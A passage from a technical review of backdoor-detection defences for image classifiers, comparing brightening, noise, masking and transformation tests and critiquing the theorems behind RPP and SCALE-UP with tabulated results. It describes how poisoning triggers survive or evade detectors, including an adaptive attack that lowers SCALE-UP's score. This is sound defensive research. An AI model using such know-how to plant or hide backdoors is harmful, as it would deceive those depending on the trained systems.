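That assumption is harmless for a white trigger, where a is 1 and the second term can't be negative either. It fails for a dark trigger on bright pictures. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, multiplying by 3 raises the trigger pixel to 0.6, which is much closer to the clean image's 0.5 than to the trigger's 0.2.

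The theorem's other assumptions also differ from the experiments. It assumes that N_p is close to N_b, so about half the training set is poisoned, but Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%. At 10% there are nine clean images for every poisoned one, so the poisoned images would need about nine times the average weight of the clean ones to hold half the vote. The target class might win with less, since the other classes split the remaining votes, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The proof also leaves out the cut at 1, which can erase a trigger. Kernel regression compares pixels in fixed places, whereas a network compares features it has learned. The theorem also describes a single pattern pasted or blended into every picture, but WaNet warps the picture and ISSBA uses a different pattern each time. These are the two attacks on which SCALE-UP has its largest advantage over STRIP.

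The remaining argument gives a reason to expect that a bright, fixed trigger will still work after brightening if the training set contains a great deal of poison. For real networks, Guo and colleagues rely on the looser idea that the network must have overfitted to the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues use the same overfitting to explain why triggers are fragile. The two claims are compatible because a network's response can depend strongly on where a trigger is but not on how bright it is.

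### How the two tests compare

Guo and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, each with a success rate of about 98% or more. PhysicalBA is the strengthened attack by Li and colleagues. TUAP is a clean-label attack with a faint pattern over the whole image, computed to push images towards the target class. The last column of AUROC values comes from a trial that used random noise of increasing strength instead of brightening.

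| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.698 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.497 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.421 |

All three disturbances work about equally well on the three attacks with a visible patch. On WaNet and ISSBA, only brightening separates poisoned images from clean ones. STRIP is no better than guessing on either attack, and noise scores just below 0.5 on ISSBA, slightly worse than guessing. Two other tests in the comparison, ShrinkPad and DeepSweep, also come close to guessing on WaNet. So whether poisoned images change less depends on the disturbance as well as the images.

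Guo and colleagues suspect that noise fails because faint patterns spread over the whole image are less robust, but they offer no theory. Brightening may spare these triggers because it multiplies a faint pattern along with the picture in dark areas and leaves a warp's displaced edges in place. Blending dilutes the pattern, and noise can obscure it. The noise trial in the last column may not have used the same networks as the main comparison, because the group trained the networks for some of its additional experiments with a little poison for other labels too.

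Brightening has its own weakness on easy tasks. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP can fail on MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that networks overfit to the clean images in these datasets as well as the poisoned ones, so that clean images also keep their labels when brightened. Even on harder data, predictions are more stable for some classes than for others. Correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933.

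### From new inputs to training sets

The AUROC values above are for new inputs. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied plain brightening to poisoned training sets and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the set poisoned, the AUROC was 0.832 for BadNets and 0.503 for Blend.

They looked at individual mistakes to find out why. Poisoned images often lost their label because clipping at full brightness erased the trigger, or because the surroundings became as bright as the trigger. In one example, the Blend pattern had practically vanished at a brightness factor of 7. Clean images kept their label when the main object was dark, since its outline survived on a white background. Some images kept their label even after turning completely white, because the network happened to put a blank image in the same class.

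*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism and avoids the limit on brightness by changing the network instead of the picture. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using learned parameters. The method multiplies these parameters by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards. In networks with a backdoor, confidence then falls for clean inputs but hardly changes for inputs with the trigger. The paper gives a different reason for this steadiness, based on a theorem that, under its assumptions, a strong enough amplification pushes every input into the target class, where inputs with the trigger already are. If that is right, confidence should also stay steady for a clean picture of an aeroplane when "aeroplane" is the target class.

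Pal and colleagues keep the brightening but first remove most of the picture. Their method, MSPC, learns a mask m, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep, and uses the same mask for every image. It subtracts a small constant τ from each pixel, so that the trigger reaches full brightness at a larger multiplier, then applies the mask and multiplies the result by each whole number from 2 to 12. Each of the 11 copies counts +1 if the model gives it the same label as the original image and −1 if it doesn't, and the score is the average. An image that keeps its label in 8 copies scores (8 − 3)/11, about 0.45. Because the number of copies is odd, the score is never 0. MSPC flags every image with a positive score, so the defender needs no calibration set.

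A good mask covers the trigger and nothing else, but the defender can find the trigger only by knowing which images are poisoned. MSPC deals with this circularity by alternating between the two problems:

1. Start with a mask that keeps every pixel.
2. Score all the training images and treat those with a positive score as suspects.
3. Adjust the mask to fit the suspects.
4. Score all the images again with the new mask, and repeat.

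Step 3 looks for the mask that minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/11) · Σₙ KL( p(xᵢ) ‖ p(n·m·(xᵢ − τ)) ) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here N is the number of training images, wᵢ is 1 for a suspect and 0 for any other image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The first part rewards a mask that preserves the network's predictions for the suspects. The last part, weighted by λ, penalises a large mask by adding up its values. Frogs, ships and lorries appear in different places and shapes, so no small mask can preserve them all. A trigger in a fixed place needs a much smaller mask. Once the mask preserves little besides the trigger, clean images lose their objects and their predicted labels start to change.

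This works even when most of the suspects are clean. With Blend, plain brightening flagged 12.7% of the poisoned images and 18.3% of the clean ones, so only about 600 of some 8,900 suspects were poisoned. MSPC's first round also subtracts τ, so its suspects would differ somewhat, but it ended up flagging 99.9% of the poisoned images and 10.4% of the clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.953. For BadNets the AUROC rose to 0.951. The method did badly on DFST, an attack that works through deeper features of the image. Its AUROC there was 0.575, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation.

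They also tested STRIP on training images. It scored 0.896 on WaNet, far above the 0.475 that Guo and colleagues measured on new inputs, but the two papers' set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. STRIP also worked on clean-label poison, scoring 0.989 on the label-consistent attack, compared with 0.542 for Chen and colleagues' feature-consistency score. When the trigger on a real aeroplane survives the blending, the trigger and the aeroplane both lead the model to predict "aeroplane". On BadNets, two opposite rules were both almost perfect. Flagging the images that changed most when rotated and shifted scored 1.000, and flagging those that changed least when blended scored 0.9996.

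## Random noise with a calibrated false-alarm rate

Lin and colleagues designed their detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), for training sets from the start. Like STRIP, it flags images whose predictions hardly change, but it adds random noise instead of blending in other images. Lin and colleagues also claim a mathematical limit on the share of clean images that RPP flags, and a condition under which it is certain to catch a poisoned image.

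### The score for one picture

For every pixel value in the picture, the defender draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the pixel. This gives one noisy copy. The score averages the largest change in any class's probability over J such copies:

S(x) = (1/J) · Σⱼ maxₖ | pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ) |,

where pₖ is the probability that the preliminary model gives to class k and εⱼ is the noise in copy j. Here is the calculation for the frog with the grid, with J = 3 and invented probabilities:

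| | Aeroplane | Frog | Bird | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| Noisy copy 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Noisy copy 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copy 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.43)/3, or about 0.18. If the model gives an unmarked frog image 0.90 for "frog" and gives its three noisy copies 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45, the image's score is at least 0.60.

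Unlike STRIP's entropy, this score compares each copy with the original, so it also registers a confident switch from one class to another.

Whether 0.18 is suspicious depends on the network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Lin and colleagues found that the right threshold was around 0.5 when all classes were the same size and around 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. The defender therefore has to work out a new threshold for each preliminary model.

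### A threshold from clean images

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking. The defender takes n images known to be clean, computes their scores with the preliminary model and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k, where

k = ⌈α(n + 1)⌉,

α is the false-positive rate the defender is aiming for, and the brackets mean rounding up. Lin and colleagues mostly use n = 100 and α = 0.05, so k is 5.05 rounded up to 6. RPP flags every inspected image that scores at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score.

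To see how often this flags a clean image, take one new clean image and put its score in line with the other 100. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, nothing distinguishes it from them, and it is equally likely to be in any of the 101 positions. RPP flags it if it is in one of the lowest six. The chance of that is 6/101, or about 5.9%, and in general

k/(n + 1) ≤ α + 1/(n + 1).

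This is slightly above the 5% target because of the rounding. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) effectively rounds down, which would make the threshold the fifth-lowest score and the false-positive rate 5/101, just under 5%.

To set STRIP's threshold, Gao and colleagues had to assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution. The ranking works for a distribution of any shape, although tied scores complicate it, and it requires no assumptions about the poisoned images. But the clean images under inspection must be interchangeable with the calibration images. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of false alarms among the flagged items and allows outliers from any mixture of sources, but it still requires ordinary test items to follow the same distribution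 as the calibration data.

### The two theorems as printed

Lin and colleagues state the guarantee in two theorems, and both contain a mistake. According to Theorem 5.3, a clean image scores at or above the threshold with a probability of at least

1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

which is 96.0% for n = 100 and α = 0.05. The ranking gives 95/101, or 94.1%, and in general at least 1 − α − 1/(n + 1), so the last term has the wrong sign. A calibration set of one image makes this obvious. With n = 1 and α = 0.5, the threshold is that image's own score, and the theorem would mean that every other clean image scores at least as high. The true chance is one half. The proof goes wrong by counting one position too many, and then treats the rounding as if it raised the probability when it lowers it.

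Theorem 5.4 puts the false-positive rate at no more than α + 1/(n + 1), or 6.0%, which agrees with the ranking but contradicts Theorem 5.3, which would imply at most 4.0%. Lin and colleagues state the 6.0% limit for any given set of 100 calibration images, but the ranking argument supports it only as an average over all the sets the defender might draw. If a set includes few images with low scores, the threshold will be too high, and RPP will flag too many clean images for as long as the defender uses that set.

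Bates and colleagues show that, over different draws of the calibration set, the false-positive rate exactly follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For the sixth-lowest of 100 scores it is Beta(6, 95), which has a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets therefore give a rate above the supposed limit of 6.0%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 10.2%. Lin and colleagues derive a Beta distribution for the same quantity in their own appendix, which contradicts the claim that it has a fixed limit. They are right in the second half of their theorem that the chance of exceeding α by any given margin approaches zero as the calibration set grows.

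Inspecting more images doesn't average out the effect of an unlucky calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the results for different test points depend on one another because they share one calibration set. If a defender expects about 2,970 false alarms from 50,000 clean images but draws a calibration set that gives a false-alarm rate of 10.2%, they get about 5,100. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the guarantee hold for a chosen share of defenders, such as 90%, but it lowers the threshold and so catches fewer outliers.

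### More false alarms than the ranking allows

Lin and colleagues tested RPP against BadNets on four datasets with n = 100 and α = 0.05. TinyImageNet here has 50 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet10 has ten classes of larger ones. Each range covers several imbalance ratios, from balanced data up to a ratio of 200 (100 for TinyImageNet).

| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
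|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8–100% | 1.2–23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4–99.9% | 5.9–29.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.3–100% | 2.0–31.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 84.5–96.7% | 11.6–24.6% |

The lowest rate on CIFAR-10 matches the expected 5.9%, but the highest, 29.6%, is five times as large. Bad luck with the calibration set can't explain that, because 29.6% is about ten standard deviations above the mean of the Beta distribution. On ImageNet10, every imbalance ratio produced a rate of at least 11.6%, and a rate that high should occur in only about one draw in 50. Lin and colleagues also averaged their results over several runs, which should have reduced the effect of luck.

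The arithmetic assumes that the clean images under inspection are interchangeable with the calibration images. If the arithmetic is right and chance isn't the cause, that assumption must have failed.

One possible difference is the mix of classes. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images of one class and 25 of each of the other nine, about 96% of the images belong to the largest class. A network trained on them may predict that class so readily that noise hardly affects the prediction. If the calibration set has equal numbers from all ten classes, less stable images largely determine the threshold, which is then too high for the largest class.

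Lin and colleagues say that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the inspected data, but they also describe keeping a balanced set in storage and resampling it to fit the local class mix. When they repeated the BadNets tests with a calibration set that had the same imbalance as the training set, the false-positive rates were lower:

| Dataset | Clean images flagged with a matched calibration set |
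|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.9–11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0–12.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.7–4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 7.3–13.7% |

This suggests that the class mix explains part of the excess, though the evidence is weak. When Lin and colleagues compared RPP with twelve other defences, RPP flagged only 3.2% to 14.3% of the clean images under BadNets on CIFAR-10, even though α, n and σ were the same as in the test where it flagged up to 29.6%. Some other difference between the experiments must therefore matter too.

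The class mix also can't explain the false alarms on balanced CIFAR-10, where RPP flagged 16.2% of the clean images under the Sleeper Agent attack and 19.6% under Narcissus. Another possible cause is that the preliminary model has trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images, which may make its predictions for the inspected ones steadier. Clean training images would then score lower than the calibration images, and more would fall below the threshold. Lin and colleagues don't test this, and the effect would have to vary between attacks, because the rate under BadNets was 5.9% on the same balanced data.

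An impure calibration set is a less likely cause. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers among the calibration data usually make such tests too cautious. A poisoned image in RPP's calibration set would normally have a low score and lower the threshold, so RPP would flag fewer clean images but also miss more poisoned ones. The false-positive rate would rise only if the poisoned images scored higher than the clean ones.

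Lin and colleagues tested their limit on 1,000 held-out clean CIFAR-10 images. They drew 100 for calibration, measured the false-positive rate on the other 900, and repeated this 300 times. They report a 95th percentile between 4.0% and 5.5%, depending on the imbalance ratio, and conclude that the limit of 6.0% holds. But under the Beta distribution the 95th percentile is about 10%, whatever network produced the scores, so the published figures look more like averages. The calibration and test images also came from the same held-out pool, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-positive rate on clean images in the training set, where problems are likely.

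An earlier theorem in *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) addresses both problems. CBD, the detector that inspired RPP, checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. Its theorem allows the false-positive rate to vary with the calibration set, and for 100 calibration scores and α = 0.05 it gives the same Beta(6, 95) as an upper limit on that variation. It also allows the calibration scores to differ from those of the inspected models, as long as the difference makes false alarms rarer. For RPP, the equivalent condition would be that clean training images score at least as high as the calibration images. If training makes their predictions steadier, they will score lower instead, and the condition will fail.

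### The certificate and what its proof shows

The second claim is that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the trigger is large enough. The size of a trigger, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to the pixel values. If values run from 0 to 1, a 3×3 patch that changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.2 has a size of about 1.04. Theorem 5.1 gives the minimum as

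R = σ · [ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(b) ],

where p is the probability of the target class for the picture with the trigger, ζ is an upper limit on that picture's score, and b is an upper limit on how often noisy copies of the picture without the trigger end up in the target class. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64.

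The theorem assumes that noise lowers the target class's probability for a picture with the trigger. A drop is almost unavoidable when the probability starts close to 1. Lin and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, and it held for at least 99.6% of the pictures.

The proof starts from the picture without the trigger, whose noisy copies end up in the target class at most a share b of the time. Adding the trigger shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. A known result about Gaussian noise limits how much such a shift can matter: the share in the target class can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + ‖δ‖/σ). Since the picture with the trigger has a probability of p before the noise, the noise must lower that probability by at least the difference, and so

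S ≥ p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + ‖δ‖/σ).

That is a lower limit on the score, but RPP flags low scores, so guaranteeing detection would require an upper limit. Lin and colleagues then assume that the score is at most ζ and deduce that the trigger's size is at least R. If ζ is the detection threshold, this shows that every poisoned image RPP detects has a trigger of at least size R. The theorem states the converse, that RPP detects every image with a trigger of at least that size, but the proof doesn't establish this.

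Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.99, b is 0.05 and the threshold, which Lin and colleagues use for ζ, is 0.5. Then R is about 1.62. For a trigger of size 3, the proof shows only that the score is at least 0.08, so it could be 0.1, which RPP would flag, or 0.9, which it would miss. For a trigger of size 1, the score is at least 0.73, and RPP is bound to miss it. So the calculation can certify that a small trigger will escape, but not that RPP will catch a large one. (Both statements are about the average over all possible noise, and three copies only estimate that average.)

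The same kind of argument works in CBD because CBD flags high values. It takes one picture from each class, makes many noisy copies of it and records the share of copies classified into each class. It then averages those shares over the pictures and uses the largest average as its statistic. A backdoor with a small, noise-resistant trigger raises the target class's share even around pictures without the trigger, because those pictures are close to ones with the trigger. A lower limit on the statistic can therefore guarantee detection, and Xiang and colleagues obtain a maximum trigger size where Lin and colleagues have a minimum.

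Even if the theorem were right, a defender couldn't apply it to an image in the training set. The defender sees only the poisoned image, but b describes the original without the trigger. Checking the certificate also requires the trigger, which Lin and colleagues list as an input to their algorithm. If the defender used the poisoned image instead of the original and 95% of its noisy copies stayed in the target class, b would be 0.95 and R about −1.67, a minimum that every trigger meets.

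A researcher who planted the trigger does have the original, but three noisy copies give little information about it. The algorithm estimates b as an upper confidence limit on the share of copies in the most frequent class. If all three copies fall into different classes, the usual 95% limit is still 0.865. With the other numbers as before, R is then about −1.13, so the minimum again rules nothing out.

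Lin and colleagues use the term "certification coverage" for the detection rates in the table for the four datasets, which are 98.8% to 100% on SVHN, 90.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, 99.3% to 100% on TinyImageNet and 84.5% to 96.7% on ImageNet10. They also call these figures true-positive rates, and the figures appear to be shares of poisoned images that RPP flagged. A certified rate would be the share of poisoned images that meet the condition in the theorem. Xiang and colleagues report detection and certification separately. For triggers made of small random disturbances, CBD detected 100% of the attacks on SVHN and certified 84%, and on TinyImageNet it detected 72% and certified 40%. RPP's figures are good evidence that it finds BadNets triggers, but they don't measure how often detection is guaranteed.

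### How much noise to add

With almost no noise, every picture scores close to 0. With too much, the trigger stops working as well. Lin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger and 0.3% of the training set poisoned, by adding noise to pictures with the trigger and counting how many the network still put in the target class:

| Noise level σ | Balanced data | Imbalance ratio 200 |
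|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 | 77.4% | 97.5% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 93.1% |

These percentages are close to the trigger survival rate q for noise. At σ = 1.0, the level Lin and colleagues use for most experiments, nearly a quarter of the noisy copies on balanced data are no longer classified as the target class. RPP can tolerate that if the threshold is around 0.5, because one such copy out of three raises the score to only about a third. The trigger survives more often on imbalanced data, but with a threshold around 0.001, as on the most imbalanced version of SVHN, a single such copy is enough for the poisoned image to escape detection.

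RPP worked at noise levels from 0.2 to 1.2 on SVHN, 0.1 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 to 2.0 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet10. Lin and colleagues say the results varied by less than 20% within those ranges. A defender without known poisoned images can't tune the noise to catch more of them, but any level from 0.2 to 1.2 lies within all four ranges. Using more than three noisy copies brought little benefit. With three copies, testing one CIFAR-10 image took about 0.016 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, or less than 15 minutes for all 50,000.

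The size of the trigger made a larger difference. Lin and colleagues kept it below 0.8 and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 so that the attack still worked. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

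## Which transformations disturb which triggers

The noise that Lin and colleagues add leaves most BadNets triggers working, whereas the rotation and shift in the feature-consistency test move the trigger out of place. The trigger survival rate q is therefore higher under noise, so predictions for the same poisoned image can be more stable than those for a clean image under noise but less stable under rotation and shift.

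### The point where the order reverses

A small model shows how q decides the matter. It is a simplification for illustration and comes from none of the papers. Take a dirty-label image, such as the frog with the grid and the label "aeroplane", and transform it once at random. With probability q the grid still works and the prediction stays "aeroplane". Otherwise the network classifies the picture as a frog, so the prediction changes with probability 1 − q. If d is the probability that the same transformation changes the prediction for a clean image, poisoned images are the less stable ones only when

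1 − q > d, or equivalently q < 1 − d.

If a gentle transformation changes 5% of clean predictions, any trigger with q below 0.95 makes its image less stable than a clean one. With a harsh transformation that changes 80% of clean predictions, q has to be below 0.2.

The simplest possible test makes one transformed copy and flags the image if the predicted label changes. In this model its AUROC is

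½ + (1 − q − d)/2.

The score is 0.925 when q = 0.1 and d = 0.05. When q = 0.95 and d = 0.8, it is 0.125, so the opposite rule, which flags images whose label stays the same, would score 0.875. When q = 1 − d, both rules do no better than chance.

The model uses one q for all poisoned images and one d for all clean images, but these values vary across real images. It also doesn't cover clean-label poison.

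### A corner patch under a random crop

Suppose the trigger is a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 picture, and the transformation is a random crop of the kind common in training. The defender adds a border of 4 black pixels on every side of the picture and cuts a 32×32 window out of the result. The window can start in 9 places horizontally and 9 vertically, which makes 81 equally likely positions.

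If the window moves right or down, the patch stays whole but sits further from the edge. Moving the window left by one pixel cuts off one column of the patch, and moving it three pixels removes the patch entirely. Moving the window up removes rows in the same way.

| What the crop does to the patch | Positions | Network that needs the exact place | Network that recognises a whole patch anywhere |
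|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unmoved | 1 | Trigger works | Trigger works |
| Moves it but keeps it whole | 24 | Trigger fails | Trigger works |
| Cuts off part of it | 24 | Trigger fails | Trigger fails |
| Removes it | 32 | Trigger fails | Trigger fails |
| Survival rate q | | 1/81, or 1.2% | 25/81, or 30.9% |

A four-pixel crop changes the poisoned image's prediction 98.8% of the time in the first network and 69.1% in the second. The same crop rarely changes the prediction for a clean image, so poisoned images are less stable in both networks. Even if a partly cut patch also worked, q, the chance that the trigger still works after the crop, would be only 49/81, or 60.5%.

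The order reverses only if the trigger also stays in the picture. A crop of this kind cannot cut a patch at least 4 pixels from every edge. If a network recognises such a patch anywhere, q is 1 and its prediction for the poisoned image never changes.

Extra copies help when q is moderate. With the corner patch and the more tolerant network, 31% of poisoned images keep their prediction in one cropped copy, but only about 3% keep it in all three.

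Real networks can be close to either extreme. The ShrinkPad results of Li and colleagues allow a rough check, because ShrinkPad never cuts the patch. Shrinking by 2 pixels leaves 3 × 3 = 9 places for the picture, only one of which keeps the patch in the corner. A network that responds to the patch only in its exact place should have a q of about 11%, and one that responds to it anywhere should have a q of 100%. Shrinking by 4 pixels leaves 25 places, which lowers the expected q for the exact-place network to 4%. The measured rates for BadNets were 22.7% and 1.6% in VGG-19, and somewhat lower in ResNet-34. These networks evidently responded to the patch only in nearly its exact place, and the slight blur from shrinking may have disabled some of the patches that stayed there. The strengthened version of the attack is at the other extreme, with rates of 100% at both settings.

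### Patches, overlays and warps

The next table compares patch triggers with overlays like Blend's and warps like WaNet's. The entries follow from how each operation works and aren't measurements.

| Transformation | Patch in a corner | Faint overlay | Slight warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop or shift | Moves, loses pixels or leaves the frame | Moves and loses a strip at the edge | Moves with the picture, which stays bent |
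| Rotation | Usually leaves the frame | Turns and loses its corners | Turns with the picture |
| Left-right flip | Goes to the opposite corner, mirrored | Turns into its mirror image | Bends the other way |
| Blur | Loses detail and contrast | Loses fine lines but keeps broad shapes | Loses the sharp edges that show the bending |
| Erasing a rectangle | Disappears if the rectangle covers it | Stays everywhere else | Stays everywhere else |
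| Random noise | Stays visible if its contrast is high | Can disappear in the noise | Can disappear in the noise |
| Blending in another picture | Loses contrast | Becomes fainter still | Competes with the other picture's edges |
| Brightening | Stays in place, and disappears only if its surroundings turn white too | Grows stronger until the picture turns white | Stays until the picture turns white |

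Rotation is especially effective against a patch in a corner because it usually moves the patch out of the frame. The centre of a 3×3 corner patch is about 20.5 pixels from the centre of the picture, but the middle of each edge is only 16 pixels away. The centre of the patch therefore stays in the frame only if the angle is within about 6 degrees of a multiple of 90 degrees, which is true of about one random angle in seven. So q is at most about 0.14, even for a network that recognises the patch anywhere and at any angle. A patch in the middle of the picture rotates in place and stays in the frame.

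A flip has no random element, so making more flipped copies of an image does not change the result. For a given trigger and network, flipping either nearly always disables the trigger or nearly always leaves it working.

The feature-consistency score was tested on poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets with all 36 ordered pairs of six transformations: rotation, shift, flip, crop, blur and erasing. Precision was the share of poisoned images in the top 5% of scores and the share of clean images in the bottom 20%. With BadNets and Blend, most pairs gave a precision at or near 100% at both ends. The clear failure was two flips in a row, which restore the original picture and so produce no change in features to measure.

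Pairs with erasing as the second step also did somewhat worse. The group suggests that the erased rectangle may miss the trigger. That is plausible when the trigger is a small patch, but the rectangle should be just as likely to miss it when erasing comes first, so this doesn't explain why the order mattered.

The trial shows that many transformations are good enough, but it is a poor way to tell which is best. The top group had room for only 56% of the poisoned images, so up to 44% of the triggers could have survived a transformation without any clean image entering that group. A crop with a q of 0.31 and a rotation with a q near zero could both have produced a top group that was 100% poisoned.

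### Opposite results from the same transformation

A wider search gives survival rates for single transformations. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, evaluated 71 of them on three backdoors. One trigger was a small visible pattern in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, and another was an invisible disturbance of the whole picture. The third was a watermark across photographs of celebrities. The group discarded every transformation that pushed accuracy on clean pictures below 70% for any of the three networks. These are the six that reduced the attacks most, with the attack success rate first and the accuracy on clean pictures second:

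| Transformation | Corner pattern | Invisible pattern | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% / 89.5% | 98.5% / 90.0% | 100% / 96.0% |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 25.0% / 84.0% | 64.5% / 80.5% | 87.0% / 74.0% |
| Lightening and median filter | 28.5% / 81.5% | 68.0% / 79.0% | 82.0% / 94.0% |
| Shrinking and median filter | 50.5% / 87.0% | 67.0% / 84.5% | 83.9% / 94.5% |
| Shrinking and random padding | 62.5% / 87.5% | 65.0% / 84.5% | 94.0% / 95.5% |
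| Higher contrast and median filter | 64.5% / 70.5% | 71.5% / 73.5% | 99.0% / 83.5% |
| Pincushion distortion | 99.0% / 89.0% | 97.0% / 71.5% | 89.0% / 95.5% |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes small specks. Pincushion distortion bends straight lines towards the centre of the picture.

The success rate after a transformation is close to q. The drop in clean accuracy is a lower limit on d, because a correct prediction can't become wrong without changing. For the corner pattern, random shift, rotation and scaling cut the success rate by 73 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5.5, so a test that flags unstable images should do well. For the watermark, the same transformation changed 13% of predictions for images with the trigger but at least 22% for clean images, so that test would have ranked the clean images as more suspicious.

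With 200 pictures in each group, a gap of 13% to 22% could be partly luck. Two other cases are clearer. The median filter with higher contrast changed 1% of the predictions for watermarked faces and at least 12.5% of those for clean faces. Pincushion distortion lowered the success rate of the invisible pattern by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 18.5 points. Each view of poisoned images is therefore correct for some of the cases in this table.

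None of the six transformations came close to disabling the watermark or the invisible pattern. Qiu and colleagues also applied all six in a row. This worked against the corner pattern, but the other two attacks still succeeded often, and accuracy on clean images fell. Their final method therefore retrains the network briefly on 10,000 distorted clean images before transforming any input.

### ShrinkPad and DeepSweep as detectors

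ShrinkPad and DeepSweep were meant to correct a network's answers, but either can also serve as a test. In their comparison on new inputs, Guo and colleagues, the group behind SCALE-UP, obtained these AUROC values:

| Attack | ShrinkPad, CIFAR-10 | ShrinkPad, Tiny ImageNet | DeepSweep, CIFAR-10 | DeepSweep, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Label-consistent | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.921 | 0.930 |
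| PhysicalBA | 0.631 | 0.672 | 0.946 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.743 | 0.759 |
| WaNet | 0.531 | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| ISSBA | 0.513 | 0.492 | 0.729 | 0.714 |

Moving PhysicalBA's trigger does little to disrupt it, because the network has learned it in many positions, and ShrinkPad's score drops from 0.951 to 0.631 on CIFAR-10. DeepSweep's score hardly drops, probably because its median filters damage the pattern itself and its retraining weakens the backdoor.

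If the ShrinkPad test flags images whose predictions change, the small model predicts a score of 0.5 or lower for PhysicalBA when the trigger always survives. The score of 0.631 suggests that the trigger sometimes failed, perhaps because the test shrank the images more than training did.

An attacker can also push q down. Guo and colleagues trained a network to put pictures with a BadNets trigger into the target class but to give brightened versions of those pictures their true labels. The AUROC of SCALE-UP fell to 0.467. However, weak random noise that barely affected the ordinary attack often disabled the altered one. The attacker in this experiment changed the training loss, which someone who only supplies pictures can't do. Adding brightened, correctly labelled pictures with the trigger to the dataset might have a similar effect, but the group didn't try that.

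### The cost of a stronger transformation

A defender who suspects that the trigger survives could shrink, rotate or blur the picture more. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *REFINE* by applying ShrinkPad with increasing padding to a network with a BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate fell, but so did accuracy on clean pictures. In plots of the network's features, the centre of the clean pictures moved further from its original place as the padding grew.

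In the small model, more padding lowers q and raises d. The gap between poisoned and clean images, 1 − q − d, grows only while q falls faster than d rises, so the strongest transformation is not necessarily the best one for a stability test.

*REFINE* also offers a theorem. The average change in a network's predictions is at most

2α√K · W,

where K is the number of classes, W is a distance between the distributions of the features before and after the transformation, and α measures how closely the transformed picture depends on the original. So a transformation that barely moves the features can't change the predictions much. The theorem doesn't show that a large movement disables the trigger, since it gives only an upper limit. And for a fixed operation such as a flip, the original determines the result completely, α has no finite value and the limit is empty.

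The measurements are more useful. Chen, Shao and colleagues compared ShrinkPad with two methods that rebuild the picture. BDMAE hides parts of it and fills them in with a trained network, and ZIP relies on a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step. These are the attack success rates that remained on CIFAR-10, all of which had started above 95%:

| Attack | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP |
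|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.4% | 3.2% | 19.1% |
| PhysicalBA | 13.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% |
| Label-consistent | 9.6% | 4.6% | 90.1% |
| Blend | 5.9% | 84.8% | 3.7% |
| WaNet | 34.8% | 99.9% | 7.6% |
| BATT | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
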